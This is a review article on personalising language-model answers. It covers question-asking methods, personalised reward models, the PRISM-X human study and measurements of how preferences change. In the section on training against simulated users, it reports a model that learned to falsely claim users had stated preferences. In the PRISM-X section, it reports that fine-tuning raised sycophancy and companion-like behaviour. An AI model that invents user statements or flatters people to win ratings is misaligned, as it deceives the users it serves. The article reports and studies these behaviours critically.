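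$$\text{gain}(c) = \sum_{c' \neq c} \Big(\text{variance of } v_{c'} \text{ now} - \text{expected variance of } v_{c'} \text{ after asking about } c\Big)$$

In one of the paper's examples, two users want to know why someone might walk to work, and CAPE asks both about a conversational tone. It then asks the user who strongly wants that tone about humour, and the user who strongly dislikes it about formal definitions, because people who dislike a chatty tone tend to want those. After five questions, CAPE passes each user's predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer.

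### What five questions added

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users from four of PrefDisco's benchmarks. They scaled the judge's scores so that an answer written with no information about the user scores 0 and one written with the full profile scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
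| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Population average | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CollabLLM is a language model trained to be interactive in general. The reinforcement learning entry is a language model trained to ask questions and rewarded only for how well its final answer suits the user. The population average method uses no questions and gives GPT-4.1 the mean preferences of earlier users.

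The population average is the most important comparison, because it shows what the questions themselves add. CAPE scores 4.2 to 5.8 points higher, or about five on average. That is a real gain, but five questions still leave most of the gap between the average profile and the user's own. The average profile may do so well partly because the judge gives zero for any criterion that an answer doesn't address, so naming the relevant criteria to GPT-4.1 should help even when the levels are only roughly right.

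The comparison with reinforcement learning also depends on how each method fills in preferences the user hasn't revealed. The prompted and trained models had instructions to report only preferences revealed in the conversation, and GPT-4.1 used neutral defaults for the rest. CAPE filled in the rest using data about other people. Bose and colleagues report that on social reasoning and common sense, the trained model scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. But the population average beats the trained model on those two benchmarks without any questions, so the result doesn't show that CAPE's questions are 15 times better.

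The trained model's questions drifted towards a fixed list. When two users gave different replies to the same question, it changed its next question at most 28% of the time, and in mathematics it never did. CAPE did so 39% to 62% of the time. In one medical task, eight users with different preferences all got the same three opening questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. There are 360,360 ways to ask five of 15 questions in order, and training gave only one score for each whole sequence, without showing which questions had helped. A fixed list that suits the average user is easy to learn from such a signal.

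Training against simulated users also carries a risk. In a variant where the simulated users were more talkative, the model learned to begin questions with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never stated, and the simulated users went along with it.

CAPE's rule for choosing questions mattered much less than the correlations it had learned from other users. With five questions, adaptive selection closed 24% of the gap between the population average and full knowledge, while random questions closed 21%. Adaptive selection saved about one question. On the judge's original five-point scale, random questions scored only 0.01 below the best rule on every benchmark, which is within the variation between runs. A form of uncertainty sampling, not information gain, performed best in validation on three of the four benchmarks. Without the learned correlations, asking questions barely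 improved on the population average.

This is consistent with the example of A and B, which differ enormously in how much they reveal. A selection rule adds little when every available question is moderately useful and each reply informs all the other predictions.

Asking questions could help more or less with real users than with simulated ones. Bose and colleagues removed criteria that appeared in at least 10% of tasks to focus on unusual preferences. A population average that included those criteria might do even better, so questions would add less. The simulated users also knew what they wanted and always answered consistently. CAPE needs training users with complete profiles, which are easy to simulate but tedious to collect from real people.

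### Asking with comparisons

Questions about named criteria only work if users can say what they want. PReF, the method that gives each user a set of weights on shared reward components, asks them to choose between two answers instead. Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair for which the current estimate could be most wrong:

$$U = \max_{\mathbf{w} \in \mathcal{C}} \big| (\mathbf{w} - \hat{\mathbf{w}}) \cdot \mathbf{d} \big|$$

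The vector d is the difference between the two answers' component scores, ŵ is the current estimate of the user's weights, and C is the set of weights that are still plausible given the user's choices so far. If all the earlier pairs differed only in concision, the user's weight for depth is still very uncertain, so the next pair should differ in depth.

This avoids choosing question B. When two answers are nearly identical, d and U are both close to zero, whereas uncertainty sampling would rate the pair highly because every user is about equally likely to pick either one. The method also weights each earlier comparison by how much it could have revealed. If the model gave the user's choice probability p, the weight is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when both answers were equally likely and about 0.05 when the choice was 95% certain. The method then finds the direction in which its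 estimate of the user's preferences is least certain and has a language model write two answers that differ in that direction.

With simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. That is a much bigger reduction than CAPE's, probably because the system often learns nothing new from a random pair, while a question about a named criterion always gets a direct reply. The study with 28 volunteers had no group that saw random pairs, so it can't confirm the reduction for real people.

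A system can also collect comparisons during ordinary use. In *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the system writes two answers to each request at the same time, token by token. It writes one by guided decoding with its current estimate of the user's taste. For the other, it adds a bonus for tokens whose effect on the reward is still uncertain. The user picks the answer they prefer, and the system retrains a small reward model on all the choices so far to guide its answers to the next request.

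T-POP's reward model learns nothing from other users beforehand, so it needs more choices from each new user. When GPT-4o simulated users with preferences such as concise answers, scores rose steeply over the first 20 comparisons and peaked between 40 and 60. A real person would have to read two complete answers for each comparison, one of them written partly to test their preferences.

The paper also reports that T-POP tolerates mistaken choices, but much of the method's improvement seems to come from something other than the user's choices. The score was 0.451 with an untrained reward model and 0.656 after 100 correct choices. When Qu and colleagues reversed 49 of the 100 choices, which leaves almost no information about the user, the score was still 0.610. With 89 reversed, the method should have learned the opposite of the user's taste, but the score was 0.493, still above the untrained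 score.

### Knowing when to stop

CAPE always asks five questions, but some users need fewer. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. Its method, UserAlign, generates a fixed pool of answers to one request and looks for the user's favourite. It asks the user to compare the current favourite with the answer that could beat it by the most, given the weights that are still possible. It stops when no answer could beat the favourite by more than a threshold ε.

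UserAlign needs few questions because it treats every choice as free of error. Suppose a user has weights of w for concision and 1 − w for depth, and picks an answer that scores (1.0, 0.2) on those components over one that scores (0.3, 1.0). Without error, w must be above 0.53, so UserAlign rules out all lower values. If the only other answer in the pool scores (0.8, 0.6), its lead over the favourite is 0.4 − 0.6w, or at most 0.08. That is below an ε of 0.1, so the search ends after one question. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same choice is weak evidence, so a rule that allowed for error would require more questions. One careless click can therefore make UserAlign eliminate the user's true preference, but Pădurean and colleagues argue that people are consistent enough within a short session.

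In a test of the method, 960 people recruited online chose between food suggestions or between generated images. Half followed their own taste and half played a persona. This table shows how often those following their own taste preferred the selected answer to the model's default.

| Selection method | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
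|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Random comparisons | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Random answer, no comparisons | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |

Asking people to compare answers helped a great deal. Choosing the comparisons carefully added 1.5 to 9.1 points, but the percentages for both comparison methods have standard errors of about 3 to 4 points. This matches the pattern in CAPE's experiment, this time with real people. The study had no baseline like the population average, such as showing people the answer that earlier participants had liked best, so part of the large gain could still come from answers that almost everyone likes. Everyone made a fixed number of comparisons, so the study didn't test the stopping rule.

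UserAlign starts from nothing with each request, and ten comparisons are a lot of work for one dinner suggestion. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) aims for a profile that the system can reuse. The data came from 5,652 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, who had each answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion and politics. VISTA chooses the question whose answer should reveal most about the answers it has to predict, and stops when the best remaining question should reveal only a small fraction as much as the first. It stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement in accuracy that the full set of answers gave. A standard method from educational testing, which stops once its estimate of the person is precise enough, kept at most 42%.

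These answers came from real people, but the researchers revealed them from a completed survey and didn't interview anyone. Whether someone says religion is important to them is also easier to connect to their other survey answers than to a preference for long explanations.

### The cost of asking

Information gain can't say when a question is worth the user's time, because bits and minutes are different units. *Value of Information* (2026) puts both sides on one scale:

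$$\text{net value} = \text{expected quality after the reply} - \text{quality of acting now} - \text{cost of asking}$$

Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its length suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. In the 60/40 population, giving everyone a brief answer is worth 0.6. Asking question A first raises this to 0.9, so A is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than 0.3. Question B has no value, since neither reply would change the answer.

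After one reply, the value of asking again depends on what the user said. If they picked the brief answer, a second question of the same kind would provide 0.15 bits of information but be worth nothing, because a contradictory reply would only return the system to its starting belief, under which it gives brief answers anyway. If they picked the long answer, a second question is worth 0.04, because a contradictory reply would switch the system back to brief answers. A rule that selects questions only to reduce uncertainty would ask again in both cases.

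*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. Its system, REVOIR, lists possible versions of what the user wants, predicts the reply to a question under each, and estimates how much that reply would improve its next action. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than asking every time. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that answering first was better. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt like this, and generally asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

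People seem to weigh questions similarly. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when acting immediately risks a substantial loss compared with acting on full information. In the 60/40 population, that loss averages 0.4, which is also the most any question could be worth.

The burden that questions place on a user is harder to measure than their benefit, and counting the questions is a poor way to measure it. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), people compared transcripts with equal numbers of questions and judged conversations more tiring when the questions weren't worth asking. A score for the questions' value matched their judgements of overall burden 73.6% of the time, while the questions' word count matched only 56.7% of the time, close to chance. By this measure, the trained model in CAPE's experiment would be exhausting. In one conversation, the user answered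 four of its five questions by saying they had no strong preference.

Asking too many questions can also make the answers less reliable. Xu and colleagues note that people answer long surveys with less and less care, so their last replies are the least reliable. A person may also have several AI agents working for them at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent that looks for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks.

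Asking about a lasting preference, rather than the present request, can improve later answers too. If question A annoyed the user as much as one unsuitable answer, a loss of 1, its gain of 0.3 per request would outweigh that loss by the fourth request, provided that the user's preference lasted that long.

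## What happens when personalised models are tested on real people and real text

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, often on simulated users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) surveyed 31 personalisation papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a large conference on language technology, and found that 14 relied mainly on synthetic data. Few of the 31 asked people to judge answers written for them. Two larger tests help fill this gap. In one, researchers reran several published reward models under the same conditions. In the other, 530 people compared models without knowing which was which.

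### Rerunning the published reward models

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and a pooled reward model, along with MPU, a simple baseline that gives each user a small network of their own. They then tested how well each predicted the choices of new users. They used three datasets: TL;DR, whose users favour one of two summary styles; PRISM; and Pref-LaMP, a new dataset of researchers' own paper titles.

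| Reward accuracy for new users | TL;DR | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 73.7% | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% | 65.6% |
| LoRe, alternating training | not tested | 60.3% | 85.0% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 62.7% | 51.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.3% | 43.6% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 49.7% | 65.3% |

LoRe and PAL clearly beat the pooled model on TL;DR's simple preferences, but the pooled model beat every personalised model on PRISM. MPU did no better than chance on PRISM, where new users averaged about 14 choices, some of which had to be kept for testing. On TL;DR, where new users had 100 choices each, MPU beat the pooled model by three points.

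The paper's main text gives higher figures for PRISM, with 77.9% for the pooled model and 52.8% to 74.3% for the personalised ones. These come from a subset of 139 comparisons, one per new user, which Rezk and colleagues used because some of their other tests were resource-intensive. A sample that small has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and every method scored higher on it than on the full test data. The full results in the table are therefore a better guide, though the pooled model comes first in both.

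This conflicts less with the claims made for these methods than it seems to. PReF's published results on PRISM came from 90,450 choices simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The real data yielded only about 27,000 choices and lacked the overlap between users that PReF needs. VPL also fell below the pooled model in the P-GenRM experiments. Rezk and colleagues did not test P-GenRM itself.

The bug in LoRe's data preparation had already cast doubt on its published lead on PRISM. But the rerun also put LoRe at a disadvantage, because Rezk and colleagues trained it from a half-billion-parameter language model instead of the ready-made reward model that Bose and colleagues had used.

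Larger reward models might do better in general, but not always. When Ma and colleagues tested the InternLM2 family on Personalized RewardBench, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 20-billion-parameter model in all three subjects.

### From ranking answers to writing them

Reward accuracy measures how well a model ranks finished answers, but a personal assistant has to write them. Rezk and colleagues used guided decoding for this. They first checked whether the combined score would favour the answer that the user had chosen:

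$$s(y) = \sum_{t} \Big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{\le t})\Big]$$

Here π is the language model, r is the reward for the answer up to token t, and w is the weight of the reward. Policy accuracy is the share of comparisons in which s is higher for the chosen answer.

A reward model's own accuracy hardly predicted its policy accuracy. On TL;DR, Kendall's tau between the two was 0.31 with the smallest language model and 0.08 to 0.09 with the larger ones. Tau is the share of method pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 0.31 means they agreed on about 65% of pairs and 0.08 means 54%. PAL had the highest reward accuracy but doesn't support guided decoding, so it has no policy accuracy. Of the eight methods with both measures, LoRe came first on each, with a policy accuracy of 81% against about 60% for the pooled model. Among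 the other seven, the average results with the smallest language model show no relationship between the two measures.

The correlations on PRISM were similarly weak, at 0.17 to 0.29. Part of the mismatch may come from the measure itself, which adds up log-probabilities without dividing by the answer's length. Each token with a probability of one half lowers the sum by 0.69, so 20 extra tokens of this kind lower it by about 14, whatever the user thinks of the answer.

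Pref-LaMP tests the writing directly, using abstracts and titles by 611 researchers. A language model reads an abstract and writes a title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words this title shares with the real one. Besides guided decoding, Rezk and colleagues tried in-context learning with eight examples from the same researcher, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new abstract.

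| ROUGE-1 by language model size | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or reward model | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Best personalised reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| Random examples | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

For a model with 7 billion parameters, retrieved examples beat the best reward model by 2.9 points. Reward models helped the two smallest models more than examples did, evidently because those models couldn't make good use of examples.

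The personal part of the reward made almost no difference. LoRe and the pooled model scored within 0.03 points of each other at every size, although their reward accuracies were 65.6% and 85.0%. They also matched on two other similarity measures, so the language model probably wrote nearly the same titles with either one.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit from examples is personal, either. At 7 billion parameters, random examples from the researcher's own work added 2.0 points, and choosing similar ones added another 1.5. Anybody's examples would show the model roughly how long a title should be, and a researcher's earlier paper on the same subject probably shares technical terms with the new one. Examples from other researchers would have been a useful control. The comparisons have a similar weakness, because each rejected title belongs to a different paper. A pooled model can often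 reject it because it doesn't fit the abstract, without any information about the researcher's style.

### Letting a reward model judge its own output

Earlier work on guided decoding often used the same reward model to guide the writing and judge the result. Rezk and colleagues repeated this on Pref-LaMP to show why it is a problem. At 7 billion parameters, the pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, yet they were only half a point better by ROUGE-1. The version of LoRe with alternating training scored the titles it had guided higher 96.3% of the time, but their ROUGE-1 scores were 4.4 points lower on average.

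This kind of win rate shows that guidance raised the reward model's score, which it is designed to do. If the reward model wrongly gives higher scores to titles with a colon, for example, guided decoding will add colons and the same model will score the results as improvements. Across methods, the correlation between this win rate and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every size. Reward accuracy and policy accuracy were no better at predicting which methods wrote the best titles.

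These experiments are good evidence against judging a method by reward accuracy alone, but weaker evidence against personalised reward models in general. All the reward models were small, with at most half a billion parameters. Rezk and colleagues also had to modify PReF to score a single unfinished answer, which included devising a way to set its starting values. They ruled out best-of-N as too slow, although it scores only finished answers and so avoids one likely source of error. Zhang and He improved paper titles with best-of-N, but they had far more data per person. Scoring unfinished text can't fully explain the poor results, though, because GenARM, a pooled reward model built to score token by token, did no better than the others.

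### PRISM's participants compare four models

The PRISM-X experiment put the question to the people whose data had trained the models. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants, born in 52 countries. Each compared four models:

- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as its developer Meta released it.
- **Pooled fine-tuning:** the same model after DPO on all of PRISM's participants together.
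- **Individual fine-tuning:** the same model after P-DPO, a version of DPO that also learns something about each person.
- **Profile prompting:** a generic model with information about the person in its prompt.

P-DPO places ten learned vectors in front of each prompt, as if they were extra words. Like LoRe, it builds each person's set from shared components:

$$\mathbf{e}_u = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{u,k}\,\mathbf{V}_k$$

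The V's are ten shared sets of vectors, and the w's are the person's weights. The training loss is split evenly between predicting choices with the person's own vectors and with a generic set. Liu Leqi, one of the PRISM-X researchers, had helped develop P-DPO, so the test was not fully independent, but participants did not know which model was which.

The conversations covered a free topic, personal values, a controversial issue and emotional wellbeing. For each, participants typed an opening message, saw all four models' answers and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating each from 0 to 100.

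| | First choice | Rating compared with generic | The same, adjusted for length | Length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | 355 characters |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 306 characters |
| Profile prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | 262 characters |

Fine-tuning on people's choices clearly improved ratings, but three quarters of the gain came from pooled data. Individual tuning added only 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. When ranking the models, a participant had an estimated 51% chance of placing the individually tuned model above the pooled one.

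That small advantage is uncertain. About 7% of conversations had technical errors, which led participants to give much lower ratings, and the errors seem to have affected the pooled model more. The 1.46-point figure is statistically adjusted for these errors. When Kirk and colleagues instead removed the affected conversations, the gap shrank to 0.9 points. It was 0.7 when they removed every comparison that contained an error, and 0.4 when they removed every participant who had encountered one. The standard error in the main analysis was about 0.7, so the true benefit could be small or zero.

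Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalised. If people who ask about a certain subject tend to prefer a certain kind of answer, ordinary DPO can learn this from the prompts. People who came back with the same interests would then benefit without the model knowing who they were.

The experiment is an easier test of cold start than it may appear, because all participants had contributed training data. For a new user, P-DPO has no individual vectors, only the generic set. The participants' data was almost two years old, but 92% said their written preferences from 2023 still described what they wanted.

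### Longer and more flattering answers

Length explains much of the difference between the models. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. With length held constant, the pooled and prompted models did about as well as the generic one in first choices. The individually tuned model's odds were still 14% higher than the generic model's.

Length can't explain the individually tuned model's small lead over the pooled one in first choices, because their first answers were equally long on average. After full conversations, however, adjusting for length removed the gap between the two models in rankings and halved it in ratings. These adjustments are hard to interpret because people may talk longer with a model they like, and longer answers may contain more useful information.

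Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a companion instead of a tool) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46.

With length and the other traits held constant, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 for each point of relationship-seeking. By this estimate, the rise in sycophancy corresponds to about 0.50 × 2.25 = 1.1 rating points, nearly as much as the whole benefit of individual tuning. These are correlations, so they don't prove that sycophancy caused the higher ratings. But they show how a reward model that accurately predicts what people like could make an assistant worse for them.

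In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some models were personalised from earlier conversations, some from a survey and some not at all. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information, but several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use.

The PRISM-X data also suggests that a system should be careful about learning from behaviour. Signals such as which model someone wrote to first, or how much they wrote, identified the same favourite as their explicit judgements only 30% to 39% of the time. People also found methods that use explicit judgements or stated preferences more acceptable (74 on a scale of 0 to 100) than methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history (53).

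### How well simulated users match real ones

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's background, values and written preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations first. To estimate how much accuracy was possible, the researchers compared each person's ranking with the order implied by that person's ratings of the same conversations.

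| | Kendall's tau with the person's ranking | Model pairs in the right order, out of 6 | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 0.11 | 3.3 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, real conversations | 0.22 | 3.7 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 4.7 | 68.8% |
| Chance | 0 | 3 | 25% |

Averaged over everyone, the simulated users still gave nearly the same results as real participants, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between the two sets of estimated strengths for the four models. Errors about individuals largely cancel out in an average, so a simulation can correctly show that one model is better overall and still be nearly useless for checking whether it suits a particular person, which is what personalisation requires.

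Some of the errors were systematic. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model listed as the best 45% of the time and the last only 7%, although the order was random. It also tended to bring up familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Starting the simulated conversations with the person's real opening message did not make them noticeably more accurate.

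When a real person became more flattering, the model tended to become more flattering too, but when a simulated user did, it became slightly less flattering. Tests with simulated users could therefore miss a feedback loop that happens with real ones.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers gave it only a simple description of each person, so newer models or other methods may do better. Simulations can still show whether a method finds a known preference, but a high score from a simulated user isn't evidence that the person it imitates would agree.

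### Why prompting won one test and lost the other

Rezk and colleagues recommend putting a person's examples in the prompt, but prompting came last in PRISM-X. The two findings are compatible, partly because the studies compared prompting with different methods. It beat guided decoding with small reward models in the title test and lost to fine-tuning in PRISM-X. P-DPO is the only personalised method that both studies tried. It scored 40.7 on paper titles, slightly above retrieved examples at the smallest model size. But Rezk and colleagues give the same P-DPO score for every size, which suggests that they trained only one model, so there is no proper comparison at 7 billion parameters.

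The prompts also contained different evidence. Rezk and colleagues retrieved titles that a researcher had written for similar abstracts. In PRISM-X, half of the participants had a prompt with only demographic facts such as age and employment. For the other half, the prompt also included their own written preferences and GPT-4o's summary of their past choices, whatever the conversation was about. In the paper's sample summary, a retired man wants answers that are factual, clear and well structured. This would fit most people, so it gives the model little information about him. The summaries weren't reliably better than demographics alone.

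The studies also measured success differently. A generated title scored well if it resembled what one researcher wrote, and examples can help with that by showing the usual length and vocabulary. Chat answers were judged by whether someone liked them. People liked longer answers, but the prompted models wrote the shortest ones.

The choice of model also mattered. Half of the PRISM-X participants saw a prompted model with 8 billion parameters, and the other half saw one with 70 billion, which unexpectedly got ratings 6 points lower. Prompted models scored an average of 3.6 points below the generic one, so the smaller model must have scored about 0.6 points below it and the larger about 6.6. Most of the apparent harm from prompting therefore came from the larger model, but the experiment had no generic model of that size, so it can't show whether the profile was to blame. Kirk and colleagues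 acknowledge that they did not optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better with the strongest models.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested five models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models received facts about people drawn from their real conversations, and annotators had already confirmed that these facts were relevant to the request. Even so, the annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than generic ones, and rated the two strongest models' answers only slightly above neutral on average.

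A real assistant would also have to decide for itself which facts are relevant. When Zhang, Liu and August tested this, models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, while each annotator marked only about 20%. The facts were also often poorly supported. For example, a model concluded from one translation request that someone was learning French.

The main weakness of this study is that three annotators judged answers meant for strangers. Their ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33 on average. The best language-model judge correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37, and newly trained reward models at about 0.3, so part of the difficulty lies in the ratings.

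An average can also hide large differences between people. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark that uses a trained reward model in its evaluation, compared answers written with and without a user profile. Expressive users preferred the personalised answers 62.8% of the time, but users who rarely gave feedback preferred them only 39.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant whose personalised answers won with every type of user.

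## How people's preferences change, and how assistants change them

A user who has picked long answers for months suddenly picks a short one. The user may have clicked carelessly, be in a hurry today, or have come to prefer short answers for good. Or the assistant may have been giving shorter and shorter answers, and the user has got used to them. A system should ignore a careless click. If the user is in a hurry, it should give shorter answers for now without changing its record of the user's preferences. If the change is lasting, it should revise the record. It is much less obvious what the system should do about a preference that it created.

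*Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation and noise. To cover all four explanations, the stable level has to be able to move:

$$y_t = p_t + s_t + e_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + d_t + i_t$$

Let y be how strongly the user's choice at time t favours long answers, which is all the system observes. It depends on the user's lasting preference, p, the effect of the situation, s, and noise, e. The preference then changes by d for reasons in the user's own life and by i because of the assistant.

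### Making the same choice twice

The simplest way to measure noise is to ask people the same thing again. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) did this with computer scientists who used an AI system that writes reports on research papers. For each query, the system proposed about eight ways to shape the report, such as adding a section on datasets, and the scientists ticked the ones they wanted. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their old queries.

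The new choices matched the old ones with a macro-F1 of 0.672. This score gives ticked and unticked proposals equal weight, and random guessing gets about 0.5. If people ticked 68% of proposals both times, as in the study's test data, they changed their minds on roughly 29% of them, compared with 44% for two unrelated sets of choices.

GPT-5, which had seen each person's other choices, predicted the original ones with a score of 0.664. Better predictions may be possible, because a second noisy choice isn't the best possible predictor of the first. For example, someone who picks the brief answer nine times in ten agrees with their own earlier choice only 82% of the time, while a model that always predicts "brief" is right 90% of the time. Balepur and colleagues see room for improvement with consistent users. The most consistent person scored 0.945 and the least consistent 0.434, though with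 only about 32 choices each, some of that spread is luck.

The reasons people gave show that some of the disagreement came from changes of intent, not noise. One scientist had ticked a proposal but later rejected it because they were now "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another had wanted a report on fall detection to begin with definitions, which suited its intended audience, but no longer wanted this when they imagined reading it themselves. The second scientist may well want definitions again the next time a report is for someone else.

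The study wasn't repeated after a day or two, so it can't show how much of the 29% was noise. People can also be inconsistent within a single sitting, as the mismatch between PRISM-X participants' ratings and rankings showed.

### The same person in different situations

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much people vary from one situation to another. They took three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 people, each post from a different forum, and had GPT-4o fill in personality and values questionnaires as if it were the author. They summarise their result as "state beats trait", because only 26% to 28% of the variation in scores was between people and the rest was between posts by the same person.

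However, the other 72% to 74% also includes measurement error, as *Personas Are Not People* points out. The number of posts creates a further problem. Even if everyone's scores were pure noise, people's averages over three posts would still differ by chance, with a variance one third of that between single posts. An estimate that doesn't correct for this puts the share between people at

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = 25\%$$

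Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error inflates their estimate of how much people differ. If they made no correction for it, noise alone would give almost the same result.

The researchers argue against noise as the explanation, partly because the share was so similar across all 26 traits. But with 1,667 people, noise would also give a similar share for every trait. Other results also suggest that the scores are poor. They scored each post by two methods, and the two scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. When they sorted posts into six psychological types, 94.7% of people had posts of at least two types, but randomly assigning posts to six equal groups would give 97%.

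The scores contained some real information. Posts in a forum about suicide, for example, showed more anxiety and distress than posts elsewhere, even after allowing for who wrote them. But subtracting each forum's average score hardly changed the split, so the forum explains little of the variation within people.

The general idea has better support from older psychological research, in which differences between people typically accounted for 20% to 40% of the variation in how they expressed personality traits. This doesn't make people unpredictable. If a single observation has a share ρ of stable variation, the average of n observations in different situations has a share of

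$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

When ρ is 0.27, the average of ten observations is 79% stable. A system can therefore learn a preference from choices that are each weak evidence of it, as long as the preference stays the same for long enough. If the preference changes, the system must wait as long again to learn the new one, and longer still if it averages over a longer history.

Harry and colleagues also conclude that language models are "state-blind", because the models gave similar answers whichever psychological profile was in the prompt. But the prompt told the models to answer as a person with that profile, so the experiment tested their role-play, not whether an assistant would treat a panicking user differently from a confident one.

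In a second experiment, three reward models scored the same answers with and without a description of the user. For a distressed user, one model raised its scores by 0.76 standard deviations and another lowered them by 1.12. The researchers see this as arbitrary bias and argue that an answer's score shouldn't depend on the user at all, which would rule out personalised reward models. The more basic problem is that the model that raised its scores for the distressed user did so for all six user profiles, while the other two lowered theirs for all six. The models seem to have reacted mainly to the extra text, so describing a user's state to an ordinary reward model is unlikely to make its scores fit that state.

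### Stable principles and changing tastes

Two studies of lasting change in preferences seem to disagree. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed people the short description of ideal AI behaviour they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% said it still held. In a study of everyday preferences, people often changed several ratings by a large amount within two weeks.

In the second study, *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to get realistic rates of preference change for a benchmark with simulated users. They collected 83,024 ratings. In each survey, participants rated 52 preferences from 1 to 7, on topics such as spicy food, crowds, planning and risk. They also named something new they planned to do in the next fortnight, then chose and rated six preferences that it could change. They rated the same six again at the next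 survey.

The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5% of these (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The ratings that moved that far changed by 3.64 points on average.

The results are compatible, mainly because the questions were so different. Someone can want honest and factual answers from an AI for years, yet stop liking spicy food or crowded bars in that time. The 17.5% is also a share of events, and those events averaged only 2.6 large moves each. Together, those moves involved about 8% of the ratings, even though people had picked these preferences as the ones most likely to change.

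The 92% probably overstates stability as well. People can easily agree with a reasonable statement they wrote themselves, and 46.8% of participants edited theirs when Kirk and colleagues invited them to. If both figures cover the same people, at least 39% said their description still held and then changed it. Some edits may have been corrections or additions, so they don't show that 46.8% had changed their minds. A stricter test would have asked people to write a new description before seeing the old one.

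People's choices can also change while their principles stay the same. In *DRACULA*, the scientists each wrote five rules for their ideal system. GPT-5 predicted their choices less accurately from these rules (0.603) than from their past choices (0.683). An assistant that relied on a user's written principles could therefore miss changes in choices those principles don't determine.

### How much of the 17.5% is noise?

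People rarely give something the same rating twice, so part of the 17.5% must be noise. Li and colleagues also report how the result depends on the size of the rating change they count, which helps to show how much could be noise.

| Smallest move counted | Events with two to five such moves |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

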